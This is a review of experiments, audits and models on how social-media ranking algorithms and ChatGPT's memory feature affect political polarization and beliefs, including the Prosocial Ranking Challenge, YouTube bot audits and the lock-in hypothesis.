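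The argument has since turned to the role of companies in such research. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two academics from the Meta project, rejected the charge that they had let the company control how variables were coded. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* maintained that relying on a platform's own classifiers and categories makes findings harder to replicate, and cited the emergency measures as a further problem. Independent experiments avoid this dependence, but Gauthier and colleagues had to work with a smaller sample and mostly self-reported compliance, and X could also have changed its algorithm during their study without telling them.

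### Years, other people and retraining

Three months is long for an experiment but short compared with the time many people have spent on these platforms. The seven-week X result can't simply be scaled up to a decade, because the effect may level off, fade or grow. Widmer says that practical and funding limits rarely allow researchers to observe people for more than a couple of weeks. Longer comparisons usually lack random assignment. In Straight Arrow News' *Social media like X changes your politics*, the political economist Theo Serlin reports that people who used Twitter before Elon Musk bought it later became more conservative relative to non-users. That difference could reflect anything that changed on the platform under Musk, or other reasons the two groups' views diverged.

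These experiments also change the feeds of only a few thousand scattered people. As Guess and colleagues acknowledged, participants on a chronological feed still read posts by friends whose feeds were algorithmic. If the algorithm changes what those friends think and write, it can influence both groups, and comparing them will miss that part of the effect.

Switching everyone at once might also change how people are connected. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated this in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, using a model fitted to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. When all the simulated users moved to a chronological feed, they spread their retweets across more accounts, and the accounts' audiences became less separate. An experiment that surveys individuals cannot detect such a change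 in the network. However, the simulation does not model opinions, so it does not show whether people in these less separate audiences would change their opinions.

Experiments of this design also cannot measure the effect of retraining. Everyone on the algorithmic feed receives rankings from the same system, which learns from the behaviour of users across the platform. If X retrained its model during those seven weeks, the participants contributed a tiny share of the data, and any change in the model reached both the people who had just switched the algorithm on and those who had always used it. To measure the effect of retraining, a platform would have to divide its users into groups, train a separate model on each group's data, and compare the groups' opinions after several rounds of retraining.

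## Experiments that change what a recommender ranks or suggests

Switching from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one changes many things at once. In the Meta experiment, it reduced uncivil content but increased content from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of two such changes on opinions could cancel out. To find out which feature of a feed matters, researchers have to change one feature and keep the rest the same. Until recently, they needed a platform's cooperation to do this.

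Outside researchers now have two ways around that. One is an extension that participants install in their web browser. When a participant opens a feed, the extension intercepts the posts and sends them to the researchers' server, which scores and reorders them for the extension to display. This takes up to a few seconds, so the comparison group gets the same delay. The researchers can only rearrange the posts the platform supplies or mix in posts from elsewhere, and they can't reach the phone apps, where most people read their feeds. The other way is to build a copy of a platform's interface and control everything in it.

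### Raising and lowering hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to change how much partisan hostility people saw on X in the summer before the 2024 US election. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and these initially made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

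The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. The researchers ran two experiments, each with its own comparison group. Everyone had three days of their ordinary feed, followed by seven days of either the altered feed or the ordinary one. The first experiment (727 people) moved hostile posts so far down the feed that people saw 91% fewer of them. The second (529 people) inserted hostile posts that matched the user's politics, taken from other participants' feeds, and people saw 23% more. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they had removed nothing from the feeds. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect of the extension, so they were unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

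The day after the experiment, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 points colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with at least three years of the long-run rise in partisan animosity in the United States. Quattrociocchi, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, also considered a two-point shift meaningful by the standards of polarization research.

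Both intervals come close to zero. Based on a 70-person pilot, the researchers planned for a 95% chance of detecting a 2-point effect, but the width of the final intervals implies that the chance was closer to one half. The two experiments together provide stronger evidence, because separate groups moved in opposite directions, as predicted. If both measured the same effect with opposite signs, the best combined estimate is about 2.3 points, with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 3.8.

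Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. Lowering exposure removed about 15 of the hostile posts, while raising it added only about four, so it is a little odd that the two effects were similar in size. Perhaps the added posts had more influence because they matched the user's politics, or perhaps the estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference.

In short surveys inside the feed, people also reported feeling less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more, by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. The survey after the experiment found no significant change in emotions. Nobody surveyed the participants again weeks later, so the change in warmth may have faded too.

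The altered feeds had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Participants engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. A recommender trained on these reactions would therefore tend to show more political posts, including hostile ones, without favoring hostile posts over moderate ones.

### Five alternative rankings over six months

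*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people. Of these, 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings, and the rest each received one of five alternatives. Three of the alternatives came from a competition among researchers. The team chose the other two, which use "bridging" scores that rate posts for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.

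| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Change in affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved posts and comments with high bridging scores up | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved insults and moral outrage down | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of either party | Lower, not significant |
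| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 SD |

Affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankings. The measure combines ratings of warmth towards each party with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the warmth ratings alone, the gap between people's own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, because people felt both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

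All five estimates are in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because every ranking was compared with the same group. If that group became more hostile by chance, every ranking would appear to reduce polarization. The experiment was also too small to tell the rankings apart.

Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD.

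With the new rankings, users spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but about 19 more on X. The researchers conclude that a platform can reduce polarization without necessarily losing engagement. The result for X supports this, although one of the five rankings, Diverse Approval, reduced time there. On Facebook, the new rankings slightly reduced engagement.

Of 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and met the other conditions for inclusion, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, so comparing them is still reasonable, but the results may not apply to people who soon remove such an extension.

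### Why the two effects differ

The 2.1-point change in one experiment and the 1.5-point change in the other are changes in different measures. Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 points also include people's cooling towards their own party, so warmth towards the other party must have risen by less than that. The difference is clearer in standard deviations. If ratings of the other party had an SD of 25, 2.11 points would be about 0.08 SD, three times the average effect of the five rankings.

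Chance could account for much of this, since the interval for the smaller experiment starts at 0.15 points. A small experiment that reaches statistical significance is also more likely than a large one to overestimate the effect.

The experiments also differed in how much of participants' feeds they changed. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in the browser and removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts from view. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so participants could still spend most of their social media time in phone apps, where their feeds were unaltered. Even on the computer, the extension reordered only the first batch of posts.

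Hostile posts may also matter more than constructive ones, since the ranking that moved toxic posts down did better than the one that only moved bridging posts up. However, the difference was not significant, and Add News did equally well without moving toxic posts down.

The difference in length between the experiments is harder to interpret. If the effect of a feed grew week after week, the longer experiment, by Stray and colleagues, should have found the larger effect. Its new rankings began between early September and late October, and the final survey took place in January, so people had used them for roughly three to four months. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people after one week, when the posts were fresh in their minds. Stray and colleagues believe they measured the level at which the effect settles. They may be right, but a weaker intervention would produce the same result. A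 better test would give the same ranking to some people for a week and to others for four months, and survey both groups on the same day.

The team expects larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a blog post about the results, gives three reasons: the ranking would reach phones, less hostile people would share less hostile posts, and journalists and politicians would adapt to what the ranking favours. The second and third reasons depend on other people changing their behaviour, which neither this experiment nor the X and Meta experiments could test. The post also describes the effects of an algorithmic change as permanent, but all the surveys took place while the new rankings were running, so they show at most that an effect can last while the new ranking is in use.

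### A copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that resembled YouTube. They filled it with real videos and real YouTube recommendations, which they could make more one-sided than YouTube's own. They ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total.

In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next one from four suggestions. In the balanced version, two suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched and two took the opposite side. In the slanted version, three took the same side and one took the opposite side. Participants could watch up to five videos and skip ahead after 30 seconds of each. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered surveys a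 week before and immediately afterwards. Liberals and conservatives always began with a video from their own side, while moderates were randomly assigned an opening video.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations lead people to ever more extreme material. Participants could not choose their videos. Some watched a sequence that became more extreme, and others watched one that stayed at the same level.

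Liu and colleagues found that slanted suggestions changed what people watched but had little effect on their views. They measured views on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Two of the 12 comparisons between slanted and balanced suggestions showed a significant effect, both in the third experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. Neither effect appeared in the second experiment, which covered the same issue but drew participants from a different source. In the fourth experiment, sequences of increasingly extreme videos moved people no further than sequences that stayed equally extreme throughout.

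The first three experiments had an 80% chance of detecting effects of 0.02 to 0.04. On a question with five possible answers, a move of one step is worth 0.25 on this scale, so an effect of 0.04 is equivalent to 16% of people moving one step on every question, and 0.02 is equivalent to 8%. The researchers would usually have missed anything smaller. They did detect persuasion by the opening video. Moderates who started with a conservative video ended up more conservative than those who started with a liberal one, at least when the later suggestions were slanted.

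The slanted suggestions were a mild treatment by comparison. They raised the share of videos from the viewer's own side by about 12 percentage points among conservatives and 6 among liberals. Participants made at most four choices, so the average conservative watched about half a video more from their own side, and the average liberal about a quarter of a video more. The experiments show that such a small change in one sitting has little immediate effect. They are weaker evidence about people whose suggestions have leaned one way for years.

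For example, the researchers would probably have missed an effect of 0.01 per session. Over 20 sessions, such effects would add up to 0.2, a large shift on this scale, if none of them faded, but they would not add up at all if each faded before the next session. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out long-term effects, or strong effects on a small group of susceptible people. They also had trouble recruiting enough participants for such long sessions, and suspect that controlled experiments may never be large enough to detect much smaller effects.

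Their website did not reproduce the feedback loop either. It based its suggestions on the last video but not on the viewer's longer history, and it did not learn from her choices.

### How YouTube responds to a changed history

When an extension reorders someone's feed on X, the platform still records their likes and replies, and its recommender can adjust to them. Neither re-ranking team has reported whether it did. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) tested how YouTube's recommender responds to user activity.

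The researchers' browser extension played a news video in a background tab every ten minutes while a participant's browser was open, so that YouTube added the videos to the participant's viewing history. The videos came from 39 outlets that experts rated as reliable, in a fixed mix of one from the left, two from the centre and one from the right. After trying variants of this method on 8,600 automated accounts that replayed real people's histories, the researchers recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users for four weeks in the winter of 2022–23. The first week was a baseline, the background videos played in the second and third, and the researchers used the fourth to measure any lasting effects. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a third group received neither the videos nor the banner. The analysis covers the 1,188 people who watched enough videos during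 the experiment.

Among people with the background videos, news rose from 7.9% of recommendations in the first week to 16.4% in the second and third, and from 4.5% to 18.7% of the videos they watched. Neither share rose in the unchanged group, and the banner had no significant effect. In the fourth week, after the background videos were removed, news still made up 19.0% of recommendations but fell to 8.7% of the videos they watched, about double the original share.

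Yu and colleagues then compared the two directions of the loop, using each day's figures to predict the next day's. When the share of news in a person's recommendations rose by one percentage point, the share in her viewing rose by 0.16 points the next day. When the share in her viewing rose by one point, the share in her recommendations rose by only 0.02 points the next day. The researchers concluded that recommendations affect viewing more than viewing affects recommendations.

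If these figures are taken at face value, the loop fades quickly. If news recommendations rise by 10 points on Monday, news viewing rises by 1.6 points on Tuesday, which adds only 0.03 points to Wednesday's recommendations. This calculation leaves out anything that carries over from one day to the next, such as a viewer's habits.

But a one-day interval may capture how recommendations affect viewing better than how viewing affects recommendations, because people can react to a recommendation within seconds, while a recommender may draw on weeks of history. News recommendations stayed high in the fourth week although people were watching less than half as much news as before, which suggests that YouTube was still responding to the earlier history. Changing the history had also doubled news recommendations earlier in the experiment. The figure of 0.02 therefore probably understates how much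 viewing affects recommendations over a longer period. The daily estimates also rely on statistical adjustment, because the researchers randomly assigned the background videos but not each day's recommendations or viewing.

Yu and colleagues also surveyed participants and found no link between watching more news and political participation, accuracy of beliefs, polarization or support for democratic norms. This test was weaker than the one for viewing because it compared people who had watched more news with people who had watched less, after adjusting for their assigned group, and so was not a randomized comparison. The extra viewing was about one news video per active day for two weeks, from a deliberately balanced set of outlets that was unlikely to push opinions in one direction.

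Participants chose selectively from the videos YouTube recommended. Before the background videos began, conservatives' recommendations leaned right, but the news and political videos they chose leaned further right. During the experiment, both their recommendations and their viewing became more balanced, though they still chose the videos closer to their own views.

### A sleep reminder that changed the feed

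*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a field experiment that followed the recommender's response for longer. The experiment used videos in which celebrities reminded people to go to sleep, on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For one week in the spring of 2022, the platform raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in her feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

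Only 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, versus 2.3% of the comparison group. Even so, night-time use across the whole treated group was 14.75% higher during the campaign, the opposite of the intended effect, and total use was 2.2% higher. Total use returned to normal after about six weeks, but night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Recommendations also changed in the eight weeks after the boost ended. Games made up a 3.9% larger share of treated users' recommendations than of other users', and books a 2.4% smaller share. These differences are relative, so for games they mean a rise from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%. The categories that gained most were generally those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment, which fits the researchers' explanation that the recommender had learned from people's reactions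 to the reminders.

They also considered whether the videos had worked as advertising, by making people more interested in celebrities. Treated users did become more likely to watch what the platform recommended, but the increase occurred in almost all categories and did not depend significantly on how closely a category was related to celebrities. Treated users also did not watch more live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select, so they had probably not become more attached to the platform in general.

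The feed may instead have changed because people stayed up later. The platform's ranking depends partly on the time of day, so someone who spends more time on it at 3 a.m. may see more games and anime for that reason alone. The two explanations are hard to separate because the researchers could not observe the recommender's estimates of each user's tastes.

The two experiments described here that tracked a recommender's response come closest to observing the whole loop. Yu and colleagues recorded recommendations, viewing and opinions in the same people. The sleep-reminder researchers had a much larger sample and observed recommendations and behaviour for two months after a brief intervention, but they did not ask users anything. Their records of exposure and viewing could look much the same whether the reminders created a new taste for celebrity videos or revealed an existing one.

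Neither experiment isolates the effect of retraining a model that many users share, and the X experiment doesn't either. On the short-video platform, treated users' reactions may also have changed the comparison group's recommendations. The researchers point out that this would make their estimates too low.

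## Audits and usage records of deployed systems

In an audit, outside researchers test a deployed system by giving it known inputs and recording what it returns. The inputs may come from a real person's account or from a bot, an automated account with a chosen history. Usage records cover what people did with a system in daily life and sometimes what it showed them. Researchers can study more kinds of users and systems with these methods than in the feed experiments, because neither method requires changing anyone's feed for weeks.

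An audit can show how a system responds to a person. If two bots differ only in their viewing histories and keep receiving different recommendations, the histories caused the difference. An audit of the newspaper app could show that readers who tap on articles in favour of the cycle lane get more of them, but not that anyone came to support the lane, because bots have no opinions and audits of real accounts usually question the owner only once.

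### Posts that conflict with users' values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared what 715 US users of X said they valued with what the platform showed them in September and October 2024. Participants answered a survey about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and the preservation of nature. A browser extension collected posts from their "Following" feed, which comes from accounts they follow, and from the algorithmic "For You" feed. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post by a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed, which they call amplification.

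The study compared each person's order of values with the order in the posts, using a rank correlation, which is +1 if the two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. For posts from followed accounts, the average was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. For amplification, it was −0.15, so the algorithm tended to favour posts expressing values that users ranked lower. The amplification correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, so the conflict between amplification and users' values is much clearer for Democrats.

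The algorithm amplified posts about obeying rules, societal security, and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. These estimates appear to be averages across all users. If so, the negative correlation shows that X's typical selection conflicts with many people's values, but not that X picks conflicting posts for each person. The gap between the parties might then arise partly because Republicans value tradition and security more than Democrats do.

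Epstein and colleagues think replies are a likely cause. Over the next 24 hours, participants mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Replies matched less well, with an average correlation of −0.07 for Democrats and +0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of these reactions, but code the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other reaction counted the same as a like, replies would account for about two-thirds of the total weight. If a Democrat argued with posts she disliked, the algorithm would therefore show her more of them.

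The evidence for this route is limited. The researchers had value labels for 961 reactions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those reactions (6.8%) were replies. They also call for a causal test of the mechanism. Stanford's summary of the research, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, states that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

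Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since supported part of the explanation. He says in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that the model's reply predictions had been the largest source of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger. According to Bier, X changed the algorithm in July 2026 to favour predicted replies to friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The audit may therefore describe a version of the feed that X has replaced.

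### Ranking by what people say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people about individual posts instead of general values. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets in the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users. Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it, what emotions it expressed, and, if it was political, how it made them feel about each side.

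Tweets in the algorithmic feed expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD) than those in the chronological feed. Participants said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about the other side (−0.17 SD). They wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall (0.06 SD), but wanted its political tweets less (−0.18 SD). Engagement was therefore a particularly poor measure of which political tweets users said they wanted.

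The researchers next built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see out of about 20. It was less angry and partisan than Twitter's algorithmic feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues warn that ranking by stated preferences could therefore strengthen echo chambers, in which people mostly encounter views they already hold.

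However, a platform could choose from many more posts than these 20. Readers might welcome polite posts from the other side, but Twitter's algorithm, which supplied about half of the tweets, may have offered few of them. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets sharply reduced hostility towards the other side without increasing readers' exposure to their own side.

The audit captured immediate reactions to tweets, which may fade or cancel each other out within a day. In the Meta experiment, switching off the algorithm for three months had no significant effect on affective polarization. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, because the algorithm influences whom people follow, as it did in the X experiment. The difference between the two feeds may therefore understate the algorithm's total effect.

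### Does the algorithm follow demand?

People may seek out partisan content for their own reasons, with the algorithm merely supplying it. The best-known evidence for this view comes from YouTube between 2020 and 2023, after the company changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce what it called borderline content.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans from July to December 2020 for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. Their browser extension saved the videos people watched and the recommendations beside them. Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on them. About 85% of the views of these videos came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel.

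The researchers also had answers from a 2018 survey for 851 participants. Those who had scored higher on hostile sexism watched more videos from extremist channels and from "alternative" channels, a milder category that is roughly "anti-woke". The researchers' model predicted that someone with the lowest score would watch less than a minute of alternative videos per week and someone with the highest score would watch more than six hours, though the prediction for the highest score was very uncertain.

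Chen and colleagues then counted how often recommendations led people down a "rabbit hole". They counted cases in which a person followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel and was not subscribed to any channel of that type. This happened to 3% of participants and accounted for 0.01% of video visits.

The definition excludes people who had already gone down a rabbit hole and subscribed. Someone whom YouTube had introduced to extremist channels in 2017 would appear in these records as a subscriber with resentful views. The researchers acknowledge this problem and make no causal claim about the source of the resentment.

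In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate what people chose from what YouTube suggested. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people and assigned four bots to each. All four first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules. One took the top suggestion beside the current video, another took a random suggestion from the same sidebar, and the third took a random suggestion from the homepage.

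On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The gap was small for people who mostly watched centrist videos and larger for those who watched a lot of far-right content. With the top-suggestion rule, every ten additional far-right videos among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.03, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos was 0.08.

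Another experiment tested how quickly YouTube adjusted when a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos. After about 30 moderate videos, the sidebar's suggestions looked like those of a moderate viewer, regardless of how long the far-right history was. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after a long far-right history, and still offered a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones.

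These results are strong evidence that the recommender did not push everyone towards the extremes, at least on desktop computers in early 2023. But they do not show where the real viewers' preferences came from, because YouTube's recommender had already influenced those viewers' histories. Bots that follow rules also lack people's habit of choosing the most congenial video on a list. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, conservatives picked videos that leaned further right than their recommendations did. If a recommender learns from such choices, it could sustain a feedback loop that would not occur with bots.

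Demand can also mean what the platform's users as a whole engage with. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports a Republican skew in the feeds that TikTok gave to bots. To test whether popularity explained the skew, the researchers estimated how large it would be based on views, likes, comments and shares alone, and compared that estimate with the observed skew. Such a test could reveal a skew that engagement doesn't explain, but engagement itself depends partly on what TikTok recommended earlier.

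Few studies link usage records to what people believe. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined repeated surveys with online tracking in two large US panels, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram had no statistically significant association with a decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The analysis compared people with one another and with themselves at different times. It examined use of each platform but did not isolate the recommender's effect, and people can change their political opinions without becoming worse at judging facts.

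### How ranking changes what people post

Users also supply the posts that the algorithm ranks. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the posts available to everyone. In Clementson's view, this could explain how ranking might harm public debate even if experiments find that it does little to persuade individual readers.

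Suppose 20% of a newspaper's opinion columns were angry before it introduced its recommender. The columnists notice that angry columns get more readers, and after a year 30% of their columns are angry. The recommender fills 40% of its feed with angry columns. An experiment that compares this feed with a chronological one would find a difference of 10 percentage points (40% against 30%). A comparison with a newspaper that had never used the recommender would find a difference of 20 points (40% against 20%). The experiment finds a smaller difference because the chronological feed also includes the columnists' new work.

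Milli and colleagues point out that audits using a chronological feed as their baseline have the same weakness. Clementson's article is a commentary, however, and does not measure how much writers adapt. To measure that, researchers would need to compare whole communities of writers and readers under different ranking systems, or follow what the same people post before and after a platform changes its ranking.

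### ChatGPT's answers with memory on and off

A chatbot can also adapt to each user without retraining. ChatGPT has a memory feature that draws on a user's earlier conversations, so past questions can affect later answers. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2026) tested how this affected political answers just before the November 2026 US midterm elections. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension used each person's own account to ask ChatGPT about candidates, the administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

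The study asked ChatGPT each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the repeated questions showed how much answers varied when the setting stayed the same. Two language models rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), with the memory setting hidden.

Answers differed by 0.12 SD more when their settings differed than when they matched, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. They were at least a point closer to that party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time. The tone towards the candidates and the political leaning of the cited websites did not change, but Democrats saw the Republican candidate named first in 48% of answers instead of 56%. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate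 in only two of 576 answers to questions about voting.

In a follow-up with 167 users from the same states about a week after the election, Princeton CITP (2026) found a similar pattern. Memory changed the slant by 0.16 SD more than ordinary variation did, and answers moved 0.08 SD towards the user's party. The second figure narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07) but is close to the 0.10 SD in the earlier audit.

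After the election, ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers to questions about voting, more often than before. Memory did not explain the increase, since 17 of these answers came with it on and 17 with it off. The researchers had also changed the wording to ask whom people should have voted for, so either the new tense or the end of the election could have caused the increase.

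The audits show that a user's history affects the political content of ChatGPT's answers, though only slightly. They may miss some personalization, because a chatbot often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The researchers describe the results as preliminary and did not test whether the slanted answers changed anyone's vote or views. Experiments have found that chatbots can persuade people, but a 0.10 SD shift in an answer does not imply an equal shift in the reader's views.

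### The lock-in hypothesis

A chatbot's memory creates a separate feedback loop for each user. When developers train one chatbot on many people's conversations, those people share a loop, which might make their beliefs more alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that such a loop could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge.

In one mathematical model of this feedback, everyone wants to know the same number, such as the true cost of a cycle lane. Each person keeps collecting imprecise measurements and tells a chatbot what she currently believes. The chatbot combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each person then treats the chatbot's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes what she told the chatbot. She therefore counts her own evidence twice, and she reports her updated belief to the chatbot.

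Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the chatbot gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. When a piece of evidence travels from the chatbot to all the users and back, its weight is multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 people, λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.05, the result is 0.5. The evidence counts once, then half, then a quarter, and so on, for a total weight of 2. People are overconfident, but new measurements eventually correct their errors. If λ₁ is 0.1 and λ₂ is 0.2, the result is 2, and the weight of early evidence doubles with every round trip, so after ten trips it counts 1,024 times. New measurements cannot outweigh it, so the errors in the first few measurements remain in everyone's beliefs while confidence keeps growing.

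Qiu and colleagues proved that beliefs are certain to converge on the true number if the product is at most 1, and certain not to if it is greater. Even when the product is greater than 1, the error may be small, since people could settle very close to the truth if the early measurements were accurate.

The researchers call the condition relatively weak because, with 100 people, both weights need only exceed 0.1. But they acknowledge that the weight on each person may shrink as the population grows. If the chatbot's weights on all its users add up to 1, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the chatbot more than themselves, regardless of population size.

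Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They had GPT-4.1 Nano play both 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that summarized all their opinions. The simulated people consulted the authority and updated their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In a debate about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from about 0.5 to 0.9.

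Convergence is unsurprising when everyone listens to the same summary, but simple averaging would have left the group near 0.5. The move to 0.9 needs another explanation. One possibility is the language model's bias, since the same model played all the people and the authority. The simulated people also received no new outside evidence that might have corrected them.

### Narrower conversations in WildChat

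Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop among real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT's models. The version they used covers about 838,000 conversations over a year. They extracted the concepts mentioned in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts typically were. A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and a score of 0 means they are identical. In a tree of one million concepts, for example, the score is 0.5 if any two concepts share a branch of 1,000. The main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

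Qiu and colleagues tested whether the trend in concept diversity bent downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch suggests that the switch caused it. On the main measure, they found a downward bend at all three switches, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5, though the result for the last GPT-3.5 switch depended on the measure. Over the whole year, concept diversity fell among GPT-4 conversations but rose among GPT-3.5 conversations.

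A change in who sends the messages could also produce such trends, for instance if people writing romantic fiction came to send a larger share. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), another analysis of WildChat, makes this explanation more plausible. It found that individuals' habits persisted while the population as a whole moved towards the behaviour of its most active users.

Qiu and colleagues partly addressed the problem of changing membership by following the most active 1% of users and adjusting for each user's identity, language and other characteristics. Diversity fell after version changes on all six measures, but only two declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure was not (p = 0.07). The analysis also covers only very active users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that WildChat's users are anonymous and not representative of ChatGPT users, and that heavy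 users are especially prominent.

People may also have moved certain tasks from one model to the other. If they took their specialized questions to GPT-4 and used GPT-3.5 for the rest, the diversity of each model's conversations could change while each person's interests stayed the same. Qiu and colleagues consider this a partial explanation, but doubt that it accounts for the large difference in concepts related to values.

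A new version of a model differs from the old one in many ways besides the user data it learned from. It may write better code or handle political questions differently, and people may change what they ask it as a result. If the trend bends on the day of a switch, researchers cannot tell from that alone whether these changes caused it or the proposed loop did, in which the new version repeats beliefs that an earlier one encouraged.

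Even a real decline in the diversity of concepts does not necessarily mean that opinions have shifted. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate mention many of the same concepts, and a group that agrees about everything can discuss a wide range of subjects. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and recommend randomized experiments. A company could train two otherwise identical versions of a chatbot, one with recent user conversations and one without, assign them to users at random, and survey both groups about their beliefs.

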